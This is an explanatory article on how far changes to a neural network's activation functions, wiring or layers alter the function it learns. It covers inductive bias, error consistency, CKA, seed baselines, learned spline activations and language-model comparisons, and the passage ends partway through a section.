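# How far changing a neural network's activation functions, wiring or layers changes what it learns

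## What is changed, and what counts as learning the same function

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. A language model takes text and returns a probability for each possible next word. Engineers choose the form of the function, meaning how many units it has, how the units connect, and what operation each unit applies to its input. A training procedure then sets the weights from examples.

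Engineers have altered nearly every part of a neural network's design. They have replaced the operation inside the units, wired units together at random, used one set of weights in many layers and removed layers from trained networks, and the altered networks often do about as well as the originals. These results suggest that the data and the task, rather than the design, may determine a network's high-level function, meaning what it does at the level of the task, such as which class or next word it chooses. Design would then affect only how quickly training reaches that function and how much computation it takes. How far this holds depends on when engineers make the change and how strictly one compares the functions of the original and altered networks.

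### The parts of a network

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of comparison methods, write a network of $L$ layers as a chain of functions, each of which takes the output of the one before:

$$f = f^{(L)} \circ f^{(L-1)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)}$$

In the plainest design, each unit of a layer multiplies the values $x$ from the layer below by its own weights, sums the products, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$, the activation function, to the total. With the weights of a whole layer in a matrix $W$ and the constants in a vector $b$, the layer computes

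$$h = \phi(Wx + b)$$

Without the activation function $\phi$, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. Three activation functions come up often: ReLU (rectified linear unit), GELU (Gaussian error linear unit) and the older hyperbolic tangent.

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x) \qquad \mathrm{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x) \qquad \tanh(x) = \frac{e^{x} - e^{-x}}{e^{x} + e^{-x}}$$

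Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. A few values show how they compare.

| Summed input | ReLU | GELU | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.995 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.762 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.762 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 0.995 |

GELU is close to a smoothed ReLU, and the two are nearly equal except around zero. Tanh has a different shape, since it is symmetric about the origin and levels off at −1 and 1.

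Many deep networks also have residual connections. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so that the layer only modifies what passes through:

$$y = x + F(x)$$

When $F(x)$ is small beside $x$, the next layer receives almost what this one received.

The transformer, the design behind most current language models, stacks blocks with two parts each. Every position in the text has its own vector, and the attention part moves information between positions. Three trained matrices turn the vector at position $i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and the part then computes

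$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of a query vector and softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Position $i$ thus receives an average of the values at other positions, weighted by how well their keys match its query. Several such "heads" run side by side. The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), treats each position separately, and this is where the activation function sits:

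$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

A residual connection runs around each part. In a common arrangement a normalization step, LN, first rescales the vector to a standard mean and spread, so that the whole block reads

$$u = x + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(x)), \qquad y = u + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(u))$$

Each kind of change alters these formulas differently. A new activation function replaces $\phi$. Random wiring sets randomly chosen entries of $W$ to zero, or turns the chain of layers into an irregular graph. Weight sharing uses the same $W$ in several layers. Removing a layer deletes one $f^{(l)}$ from the chain, and replacing a layer substitutes another function for it.

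### Changes before training and changes after it

The claim that such changes matter little has two forms, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

If researchers change a network's design before training, they train the new network from scratch, so its weights can fit the new design. A good result means that training found weights that do the task, but they need not resemble the weights the original design would have reached.

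A change after training alters part of a trained network and keeps the other weights, at least at first. This is a much harsher test than a change before training. If a unit's summed input is 3, ReLU passes 3 to the next layer, while tanh passes 0.995. When tanh replaces ReLU, the next layer's weights, which were fitted to the ReLU value, receive about a third of it, and the error grows or shrinks through every later layer. A network could therefore learn about equally well with either function when the choice is made before training, yet fail completely when one is swapped for the other afterwards.

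After replacing part of a trained network, researchers often use repair training, a usually short period of further training that lets the network adapt to the new part. If the network works well without repair training, the new part does nearly the same job as the old one, or the job was unnecessary. Success after repair training is harder to interpret. If a few minutes of training on a little data is enough, most of the function probably survived the replacement. But with enough data and time, repair training becomes more like training a new network from a good starting point, and the result is then more relevant to the first form of the claim than to the second.

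In either form, the weights themselves cannot be the standard of sameness. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that multiplying the values entering a layer by an invertible matrix $A$ and the layer's weights by $A^{-1}$ leaves the layer's output unchanged. Two networks with entirely different weights can therefore compute the same function. Renumbering the units of a layer is a special case of this.

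### Inductive bias

Training examples alone never determine a function. Suppose the data consist of three points, (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The function $f(x) = x$ fits them perfectly. So does

$$g(x) = x + x(x-1)(x-2)$$

because the added term is zero at 0, 1 and 2. Between the points the two differ slightly: at 1.5, $f$ gives 1.5 and $g$ gives 1.125. Outside them they part quickly, with 3 against 9 at $x = 3$ and 10 against 730 at $x = 10$. No score on the three training points could tell them apart.

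Inductive bias is whatever besides the data makes training favor some functions over others that fit the data equally well. A procedure that reliably returns $f$ here has a bias toward straight lines, an instance of simplicity bias, the preference for functions of low complexity. The bias can come from the architecture, the activation function, the starting weights or the training algorithm, so a change of design can change the learned function even when both designs fit every example. For example, a network with one layer of ReLU units can equal $f$ everywhere, since $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. A network with one layer of tanh units can match $f$ as closely as one likes from 0 to 2, but it must depart from $f$ somewhere beyond that range, because each unit's output stays between −1 and 1 and a weighted sum of finitely many of them is therefore bounded.

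Changing a network's design can leave the learned function unchanged for two reasons. The data may cover the inputs of interest so thoroughly that the learned functions have little room to differ, or both designs may happen to treat inputs the data don't cover in the same way. Only the second gives any reason to expect the two networks to agree on inputs far from the data.

### Stricter tests than accuracy

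Most reports that a design change is harmless rely on accuracy, the share of inputs a network gets right. Accuracy doesn't show which inputs the network gets wrong. According to Klabunde and colleagues, two classifiers with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ disagree on at least $|e_1 - e_2|$ of inputs and at most $e_1 + e_2$ (or 1, if the sum is larger). Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate may therefore disagree on anywhere from none to 20% of inputs. At 99% accuracy, they can disagree on at most 2%.

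Agreement, the share of inputs on which two networks give the same output, settles where in that range a pair lies. If $\hat{y}_i$ and $\hat{y}'_i$ are the two networks' answers to input $i$ of $N$,

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = \hat{y}'_i]$$

Measuring agreement between two networks doesn't require labeled inputs. But, as the bounds above imply, two accurate networks agree on most inputs simply because both are right, so a high rate such as 98% may show only that both are good at the task.

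Error consistency removes that effect. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it to compare image networks with one another and with people. They score each answer only as right or wrong and count the share of inputs on which both networks are right or both are wrong, the observed overlap $c_{\text{obs}}$. Then they work out the overlap that two networks with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ would show if their errors were independent, and rescale:

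$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the networks fail on exactly the same inputs, 0 means that their failures overlap as much as expected by chance, and a negative value means that they overlap less than expected by chance.

If two classifiers are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, both should be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of inputs and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so their results should match on 82%. If their results actually match on 94%, error consistency is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. In a test of 1,000 inputs, both would succeed on 870, both would fail on 70, and each would fail alone on 30. Chance would produce only 10 joint failures, so the networks clearly tend to fail on the same inputs, but 30% of each network's errors are on inputs the other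 gets right.

Among the standard image networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested on altered pictures, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 had the highest value, 0.793. These two networks differ in depth (121 layers against 18) and in how their layers connect. On pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, human observers averaged 0.331 with each other, while a ResNet-50 averaged 0.068 with the humans.

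Error consistency corrects imperfectly for accuracy when the two accuracies differ. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes part of the low consistency between humans and networks to this. For example, classifiers with 90% and 70% accuracy have an expected overlap of 66%. Even if the less accurate one gets wrong everything the other gets wrong, their observed overlap cannot exceed 80%, which caps error consistency at about 0.41. The measure works best on pairs of nearly equal accuracy, which are the usual case in reports that a design change did no harm.

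Both measures depend on the test inputs. Klabunde and colleagues warn that high similarity may only reflect easy inputs, and that differences tend to be larger on out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind or range absent from the training data. This is the same gap as the one between $f$ and $g$. Machine-learning researchers call the general problem underspecification, which *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes as models having low error on familiar data but behaving differently on unfamiliar data.

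Researchers disagree about how large the problem is in practice. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that image classifiers of the same design, trained identically except for the random seed, could differ substantially on corrupted images, and that the problem persisted in models with more data and more weights. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes networks trained to judge whether two shapes in a picture are the same. All runs of a given model started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in how the examples were batched. In the two setups that generalized best, most of the five runs did well on three unfamiliar kinds of picture, while one or two did much worse on all three.

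*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts such as new places or new groups of users, found far less of this. Outside two datasets with unusually small test groups, the average standard deviation between runs was 2.6 percentage points on unfamiliar data and 2.0 on familiar data. *WILDS* suggests this may be because each of its training sets already mixes several sources, so inductive bias has less influence on what is learned. If so, a design change that is harmless with varied training data could matter when the data is uniform.

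### Comparing representations

Agreement and error consistency are based only on outputs. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this limit with two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which return the same list by different steps. To study what happens inside the networks, researchers compare representations, the patterns of unit values that inputs produce at a given layer. The units of two networks do not correspond one to one, so comparing unit 5 in one network with unit 5 in the other is not meaningful.

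The commonest remedy is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for this purpose. Feed the same $n$ inputs to both networks and write the values at one layer of the first as a matrix $X$, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and those of the second as $Y$. Subtract from every column its mean. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T} X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\mathsf T} Y \rVert_F}$$

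where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. With a single unit in each layer the formula reduces to the squared correlation between the two units. With many units, the numerator adds up the squared products over every pairing of a unit in one layer with a unit in the other, and it equals a comparison of two tables of similarities between inputs, $XX^{\mathsf T}$ and $YY^{\mathsf T}$. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, is therefore high when inputs that lie close together in one network also lie close together in the other. Rotating a representation or scaling it as a whole leaves the score unchanged. Stretching it in one direction only does not.

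Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten networks with the same ten-layer design but different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer in the same position. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 15.1% for the best of several methods based on canonical correlation.

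The usual way of estimating CKA can inflate the score when there are few inputs, so *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recommends a corrected estimate, on which zero means no more similarity than chance. A high score also doesn't guarantee that two networks have learned the same function. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that similar representations are sufficient but not necessary for similar function, because two networks may discard different irrelevant details of the input and still keep everything the task needs. But the proof counts representations as similar only if they carry exactly the same information about the input, and it defines function as what an ideal final stage could extract. It therefore doesn't cover two real networks with a CKA score of 0.9. Small differences that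 barely move the score can change a network's answer, and two networks can give identical answers despite a low score. Stitching, which joins the first part of one network to the last part of another through a small trained map, tests more directly whether one network can use what the other computes.

### The seed baseline

Training is partly random because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. A number called the seed fixes both. Two networks of identical design with different seeds end up somewhat different, and any change of design should be compared against this difference, called the seed baseline. Suppose that a ReLU network and a tanh network agree on 93% of inputs. Changing the activation function has had no visible effect if two ReLU networks with different seeds also agree on 93%, but it has had one if they agree on 98%.

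Copies of the same image classifier tend to get the same images right, so the baseline for agreement is high. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and recorded what fraction of the copies classified each image correctly. At almost every stage of training, most images were classified correctly by nearly all the copies or by nearly none. If the copies had erred independently, the fraction for most images would have been close to the average accuracy. As training went on, the copies learned to classify more images correctly, in much the same order.

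To compare the order in which networks learn images, Hacohen and colleagues scored each image by how early a group of networks learned it. The scores from two separate groups of 13 ResNet-50s had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older and much weaker network. These figures compare group averages, which smooth out differences between individual networks, so two individual networks will match less closely than two groups do. Networks that learn in a similar order can also finish with different error rates. AlexNet's final error rate was 45% and ResNet-50's was 24%, because ResNet-50 first learned what AlexNet did and then learned more.

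The pattern held across changes in learning rate, width, depth, starting weights and activation function. It even held when Hacohen and colleagues removed all the nonlinear operations from a small image network. Accuracy on a set of pictures of small mammals fell from 56% to 43%, but the same pictures were still easy across the linear copies, and the ordinary networks learned those pictures first.

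The common learning order depends on both ordinary neural networks and naturally structured data. AdaBoost with linear classifiers, a learning method that is not a neural network, learned one image collection in an order that correlated only 0.35 with the networks' order, so the data alone do not determine the order. When Hacohen and colleagues shuffled the labels at random, the networks memorized all the training images, but each network did so in its own order. The common order also vanished on artificial images of striped patches. Agreement among the 27 copies weakened as test images became less like the training photographs, though it stayed above chance even on random noise.

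Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, measured the seed baseline on a mathematical task by training 50 two-layer transformers that differed only in seed. Each network predicts whether an elliptic curve, the solution set of an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, has rank 0 (finitely many rational solutions) or rank 1 (infinitely many). Its input is 128 numbers derived from the curve, many of which record how many solutions the equation has modulo a prime. The networks were right on 98.7% of rank-0 curves and 99.5% of rank-1 curves. Pairs of networks agreed on 99.2% of test cases on average, and every pair agreed on at least 98.8%.

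Comparing the weights gave a different result. Konda moved in a straight line from one network's weights to another's and measured accuracy along the way. At the worst point, accuracy averaged 44%, which is below chance. Konda did not first reorder the units to match, so part of the apparent difference between the networks may come only from how their units were numbered.

At these accuracies, independent errors alone would produce about 98.2% agreement, so the observed 99.2% gives an error consistency of roughly 0.55. Each network errs on about 110 of some 12,500 test curves, and two networks share about 60 of those errors. Konda interprets the disagreements as small independent errors around a single shared function, and the counts fit that interpretation well enough. The test was fairly easy in one respect, because for 60% of the test curves the training data contained another curve with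 the identical sequence of numbers. On the remaining curves, a representative network was still 98.9% accurate.

The baseline is weaker for language models, at least for small ones. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds of the same size, apart from two unstable runs at the largest size, but the answers chosen were less consistent. Corrected for chance, agreement between seeds rose to about 0.7 early in training and then settled near 0.5. The correction has the same form as error consistency but applies to the answers chosen, whether right or wrong. With four equally popular options, 0.5 would mean the same choice on about 62% of questions. Some of the disagreement probably comes from guessing, since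 models this small have learned few of the answers and their guesses need not match.

Larger models seem more likely to learn the same function from different random seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the full next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models converged rapidly at first, then diverged sharply. The larger ones later slowly converged again, but the smaller ones never did. Models converged faster and more reliably on frequent words and on function words such as "the" than on rare words and content words.

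The baseline also depends on the measure. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares how much attention different models pay to each part of a text. Across 67 models, each one matched the consensus of the rest at about 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. Reruns of a single design matched the average of the other reruns at 0.78 for the smallest size and about 0.95 for the two largest, and the study takes 0.95 as the ceiling. About 0.05 of the 0.13 gap between 0.87 and perfect agreement would therefore remain even if every model had the same design.

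## Training with a different activation function

Replacing the activation function before training is one of the smallest changes an engineer can make, because it changes one symbol in a layer's formula and leaves the wiring and the data the same. The choice hardly limits what a network can theoretically compute, but it affects how fast training finds a good function and, on some kinds of data, how good that function is.

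### Why many functions will do

An activation function has to be nonlinear, but the other requirements are weak. Three ReLU units are enough to make a triangle:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$$

This is 0 up to $x = 0$, rises to 1 at $x = 1$, falls to 0 at $x = 2$ and stays there. Overlapping triangles of different heights add up to a line graph through any list of values, and narrower triangles follow a curve more closely. Two tanh units make a block instead:

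$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(kx) - \tanh(k(x-1))\right]$$

For large $k$ this is close to 1 between 0 and 1 and close to 0 elsewhere, so enough narrow blocks can also approximate any continuous curve. More generally, by the universal approximation theorem, a network with a single layer of units between input and output and any continuous, non-polynomial activation function can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, given enough units.

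The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that the number of units is practical. Suppose the target is $\sin(x)$ from 0 to $20\pi$, which goes up and down ten times. One unit with a sine as its activation function computes it exactly. A layer of ReLU units produces a line graph in which each unit adds one bend, so it needs about 20 units, and training has to put every bend in the right place. ReLU units are better for a straight line, which sine units can only approximate over a limited range.

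The functions in common use are much closer to one another than ReLU is to a sine. Swish, for example, has an adjustable constant $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{Swish}_\beta(x) = \frac{x}{1 + e^{-\beta x}}$$

The Swish function, $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(\beta x)$, is the straight line $x/2$ at $\beta = 0$ and behaves like ReLU for large $\beta$, as *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) points out. It almost coincides with GELU when $\beta$ is near 1.6. At an input of 1, for example, Swish gives 0.832 and GELU gives 0.841.

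Many recent language models use a gated unit, which multiplies two weighted sums after passing one of them through a function such as Swish. The commonest version is SwiGLU:

$$\mathrm{SwiGLU}(x) = W_o\big((W_1 x + b_1) \odot \mathrm{Swish}_\beta(W_2 x + b_2)\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists BERT and GPT-3 among the models with GELU, and PaLM and the Llama series among those with SwiGLU.

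### Activation functions learned from data

Comparing a few hand-designed functions can't show whether a much better one exists, so Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, optimized the function's shape instead. They represented the function as a spline, in this case straight lines joining about 50 points between −5 and 5, and let the optimization procedure adjust the points' heights $\psi$. The graph can take almost any shape, including jumps and waves.

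The procedure has two nested loops. The inner loop starts a network from random weights and trains it with the current spline held fixed. The outer loop then measures the network's loss (its average error) on data kept out of that training and adjusts the spline to reduce it. Each round uses new starting weights and a new split of the data. In short, the search looks for

$$\psi^{*} = \arg\min_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,L_{\text{held-out}}(\theta_\psi, \psi)\,\right]$$

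where $\theta_\psi$ stands for the weights that training reaches with spline $\psi$, and the average runs over starts and splits. Afterwards the spline is an ordinary fixed activation function. Teney and colleagues trained new networks with it and compared them with ReLU networks of the same kind, mostly plain stacks of fully connected layers. They tuned the other training settings for ReLU and left them unchanged.

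The search improved image classification very little. Teney and colleagues used four standard datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). When the spline started as a ReLU, it settled into a smooth curve much like GELU. When it started flat at zero, it became a wavelet, a short wave that dies away on both sides, and the wavelet networks did about as well as the GELU-like ones.

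The results changed when Teney and colleagues used the same pictures for a regression task. The network had to output one number, the label's position in a list of ten, instead of choosing a label. They rounded that number to the nearest position to get the network's answer. Similar pictures can have labels that are far apart in the list, so the output has to change sharply between them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for networks with four hidden layers (layers between the input and the output).

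| Activation function | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 76.7 | 73.9 | 42.9 | 16.1 |
| Learned on the same collection | 79.7 | 75.1 | 54.1 | 22.6 |
| Learned on CIFAR-10 | 57.6 | 74.5 | 41.0 | 22.6 |
| Learned on all four | 76.2 | 72.8 | 45.0 | 17.4 |

Learned functions beat ReLU even when averaged over several searches, so luck in the search doesn't explain the gains. In a separate test with one hidden layer on Fashion-MNIST, ReLU networks averaged 53.1%, the best learned function 57.2%, and the average learned function from several searches 56.6%, with standard deviations below one point. But the functions are specialized. Teney and colleagues see positive transfer between the collections, yet when they moved functions to collections they had not been learned on, only four of the twelve cases beat ReLU. Three of those four were on CIFAR-10, where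 ReLU was weakest.

To see what had changed in the networks, they measured complexity. They moved in small steps along a straight line from one training example to another and added up the changes in the output:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \sum_i \left| f(x_{i+1}) - f(x_i) \right|$$

Complexity here is measured by a total that is high for functions that wiggle or jump. In the regression tasks, learned activation functions produced more complex networks than ReLU did, and the more complex networks were more accurate. In classification, accuracy and complexity showed no clear relation. The greater complexity with learned activation functions fits the explanation that ReLU biases networks toward simple functions. Experiments on networks with random weights give separate evidence for this bias.

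Results were similar on 16 real datasets of tabular data, such as records with a date, a price and a category. In such data, a small change in one column, say from Friday to Saturday, can change the answer abruptly. ReLU networks usually did worse than boosted decision trees, which split the data at sharp thresholds, but learned activation functions closed the gap. Learning a separate function for each input column worked best and sometimes beat the trees. Even $\tanh(\alpha x)$, with $\alpha$ tuned to adjust its steepness, beat ReLU on most datasets. Where a simple function suited the data, ReLU was nearly as good.

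A test of shortcut learning by Teney and colleagues gives more direct evidence about which function a network learns. Each training picture joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, and either half was enough to give the label. A ReLU network relied on the digit, and its accuracy was no better than the 10% expected by chance when only the photograph was informative. The researchers then learned two activation functions, one on held-out pictures where only the digit gave the label and the other on pictures where only the photograph did. When networks were trained on the same ambiguous pictures as before, the first function shifted them toward relying on the digit and the second toward the photograph. Changing only the activation function can therefore alter how a network answers when the two halves conflict.

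The shift was incomplete, and with long enough training the networks went back to relying mainly on the digits. The shift also required outside information about which half mattered. This came from the held-out pictures, and the activation function carried the resulting preference into later training. An engineer who picks GELU over ReLU doesn't supply that kind of information.

The largest gains came in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. ReLU networks often show "grokking" on such tasks, fitting the training examples long before they get unseen ones right. For addition modulo 27, the search produced a function resembling a sine wave, and networks using it converged about ten times faster. A sine wave suits this task because $\cos(2\pi(a+b)/27)$, like the correct answer, is the same when $a+b$ is 5 as when it is 32. Across 22 algorithmic tasks, a single function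 learned on all of them averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. Functions learned on just one task averaged 54.0% across all 22. Some of the new networks lost accuracy on unseen examples when training continued, while ReLU networks that had grokked a task kept their accuracy.

In all these comparisons, the learned function had been fitted to the kind of task it was tested on, and ReLU had not. The results show that some tasks have better activation functions than ReLU, but not that the usual choice among ReLU, GELU and Swish makes a comparable difference.

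### Learned functions in transformers

Plain stacks of layers on small datasets are a long way from language models. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, carried the method over to transformers. They began with a small design in the style of GPT-2, with GELU in the MLP part and softmax in the attention part, and replaced both. A spline took the place of GELU. For attention, they wrote the usual weighted average in a more general form,

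$$z_i = \frac{\sum_j K(q_i, k_j)\, v_j}{\sum_j K(q_i, k_j)}$$

where standard attention has $K(q,k) = \exp(q \cdot k/\sqrt{d})$. They substituted $K(q,k) = \phi'(q) \cdot \phi'(k)$, with $\phi'$ a second spline.

In the first stage, Teney and colleagues train several transformers with different seeds side by side, all sharing the same splines. They use most of the data, for example 80%, to train each network's weights, and the rest to train only the splines. Splitting the data and sharing the splines keeps the splines from adapting to one particular set of weights. In the second stage, they freeze the splines, discard the weights and train a new transformer from scratch, on either the same dataset or a different one. A gain on the same dataset shows that the standard design was not the best available for it. The result on a different dataset shows whether the two datasets benefit from the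 same inductive bias.

They tried eight algorithmic tasks, each averaged over six seeds:

- memorizing a table that assigns a number to each pair of numbers;
- judging whether parentheses balance;
- addition modulo 97;
- finding the item that followed a given marker earlier in a list;
- adding four-digit numbers;
- the same addition with the digits reversed;
- copying a sequence;
- nested arithmetic modulo 7, such as (2−(6−1))×3.

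The new designs learned faster on every task. On ordinary addition and nested arithmetic, they converged two to three times as fast as a baseline trained at its highest stable learning rate. Results also varied less from seed to seed. Most of the benefit came from the MLP spline rather than the attention spline.

On several of these tasks, both the standard and the new transformer eventually reached perfect test accuracy. They therefore gave the same answer to every test input, and the activation function changed only how fast they learned. On nested arithmetic, however, the standard transformer fitted its training examples perfectly but still made mistakes on new ones. The new design removed this gap between training and test accuracy.

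Few of the benefits carried over from one task to another. They carried over between closely related tasks, such as addition with normal and with reversed digits, but many combinations of activation function and task did worse than a standard transformer. Teney and colleagues conclude that these tasks need inductive biases very different from the standard ones. They didn't fit a spline to several tasks at once, so they leave open whether one design could work for all of them.

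The copying task tests networks on sequences longer than those they trained on. The networks trained on sequences of 2 to 10 items and were tested on sequences of 16 to 20. The standard transformer failed completely at unseen lengths. ALiBi, an existing method that makes attention weaker with distance, helped on slightly longer sequences. When Teney and colleagues optimized the nonlinear functions of the ALiBi version on lengths 2 to 15, accuracy rose further and held up for longer sequences, though it remained imperfect. As in the shortcut experiment, they fitted the splines partly to data that the weights never saw, in this case sequences of 11 to 15 items, so the activation function again gave the network extra information about the desired function.

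On ordinary text the differences were much smaller. The first text dataset was TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. A two-layer transformer of width 256 predicted 63.7% of tokens (words or pieces of words) correctly with GELU and 64.3% with the learned function. With no activation function in the MLP, it still predicted 59.9% correctly, because attention is nonlinear too. GELU therefore added nearly four points, and the learned function, the best one found, added another 0.6. Across twelve model sizes, replacing GELU with the learned function changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +2.4 points. The learned curves looked like wavelets, as they had for images, and smoothing out their irregularities nearly always made them perform worse.

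Gains were somewhat larger on Java and Python code than on natural language, measured relative to GELU's improvement over no activation function. Activation functions learned on one text or code dataset worked about as well on another. Replacing softmax did not help, and a replacement that started out identical to softmax changed little during training.

Teney and colleagues also tried a stronger baseline with modern training methods on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. They fitted the spline once, on a two-layer model, and reused it in deeper ones. The table shows the loss on unseen text, where lower is better. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

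| Layers | Weights (millions) | No activation function | ReLU | GELU | Learned spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91 | 4.21 | 4.01 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 105 | 4.05 | 3.87 | 3.87 | 3.82 |
| 8 | 133 | 3.94 | 3.78 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| 10 | 148 | 3.91 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.70 |
| 12 | 162 | 3.89 | 3.72 | 3.72 | 3.68 |

At 12 layers, the spline's 0.04 advantage in loss means the model gave the right token about 4% more probability on average. Training with the spline took almost three times as long as with ReLU, but a polynomial approximation of the spline reached a loss of 3.69 at nearly ReLU's speed.

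The main limitation Teney and colleagues acknowledge is small scale. Their models are tiny compared with current language models, and the researchers accept that the effects of design may vanish with more data, although they see learning from less data as the point of the work. Their search also could not produce gated units.

### Comparisons in larger language models

Two studies from 2026 compare activation functions at a scale closer to that of commercial models, and they differ on whether the choice matters. In *Training nGPT*, Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026) of Nvidia trained a language model from scratch at six sizes, with either SwiGLU or squared ReLU, $\max(0,x)^2$. The models ranged from 1 billion to 30 billion weights, only some of which are active for any one token. SwiGLU had the lower loss at every size. From the smallest size to the largest, its advantage grew from 0.42% to 0.99%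 in training loss and from 0.38% to 0.82% in loss on unseen text, where it peaked at 0.94% at 14 billion weights.

So far, the difference between these two functions has not vanished with scale. Its effect on predictions is small. At 30 billion weights, the gap in loss on unseen text was 0.0097, or about 1% more probability for the right token. Its effect on the amount of training needed is larger, because late in training even a small reduction in loss takes a lot of data. Loshchilov and Ginsburg estimate that SwiGLU could save 15–20% of training after allowing for its slower computation. For comparison, the normalization method and training recipe that are the paper's main subject lowered the loss on unseen text by about 3% at the same size.

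Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PowLU*, found almost no difference between SwiGLU and a new function designed at Ant Group to avoid extreme values. When both weighted sums in a SwiGLU unit equal a large number $x$, their product grows roughly as $x^2$, which can destabilize training in low-precision arithmetic. PowLU replaces this for positive $x$ with

$$x^{\,1 + m/(\sqrt{x}+1)} \cdot \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

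and leaves negative inputs as they were. With the recommended $m = 3$, both functions give 0.73 at $x = 1$ and 15.7 at $x = 4$. At $x = 10$ SwiGLU gives 100 and PowLU 53, and at $x = 100$ SwiGLU gives 10,000 and PowLU about 350. The functions are thus similar for moderate inputs and very different for large ones.

In models with 26 million to 368 million active weights, the loss curves for PowLU and SwiGLU nearly overlapped. Jiang and colleagues then trained models of 124 billion weights on 800 billion tokens and tested them on 17 benchmarks. The PowLU model scored higher on 12 and the SwiGLU model on 5, and their scores were within two points of each other on 14. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the PowLU model scored 69.14% and the SwiGLU model 69.10%. The largest gap was on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, where the PowLU model scored 83.05% and the SwiGLU model 77.29%. It is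 hard to say whether that gap comes from the activation function or from chance, because there is only one score per model and no baseline for how much scores vary between random seeds.

Gated units can be changed somewhat without performing worse. *Masked Gated Linear Unit* (2025) tested GELU, ReLU and Swish as the gate of a modified unit with fewer weights in small language models. All three versions matched or beat standard SwiGLU, though ReLU did slightly worse than the two smoother functions.

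### Whether the networks give the same answers

These studies compare scores, but two models with similar scores can differ on many of their answers. By Klabunde and colleagues' bounds, two models that score 69.14% and 69.10% on MMLU could disagree on anywhere from almost none to 62% of the questions. The evidence that narrows this range for activation functions is mostly older and indirect.

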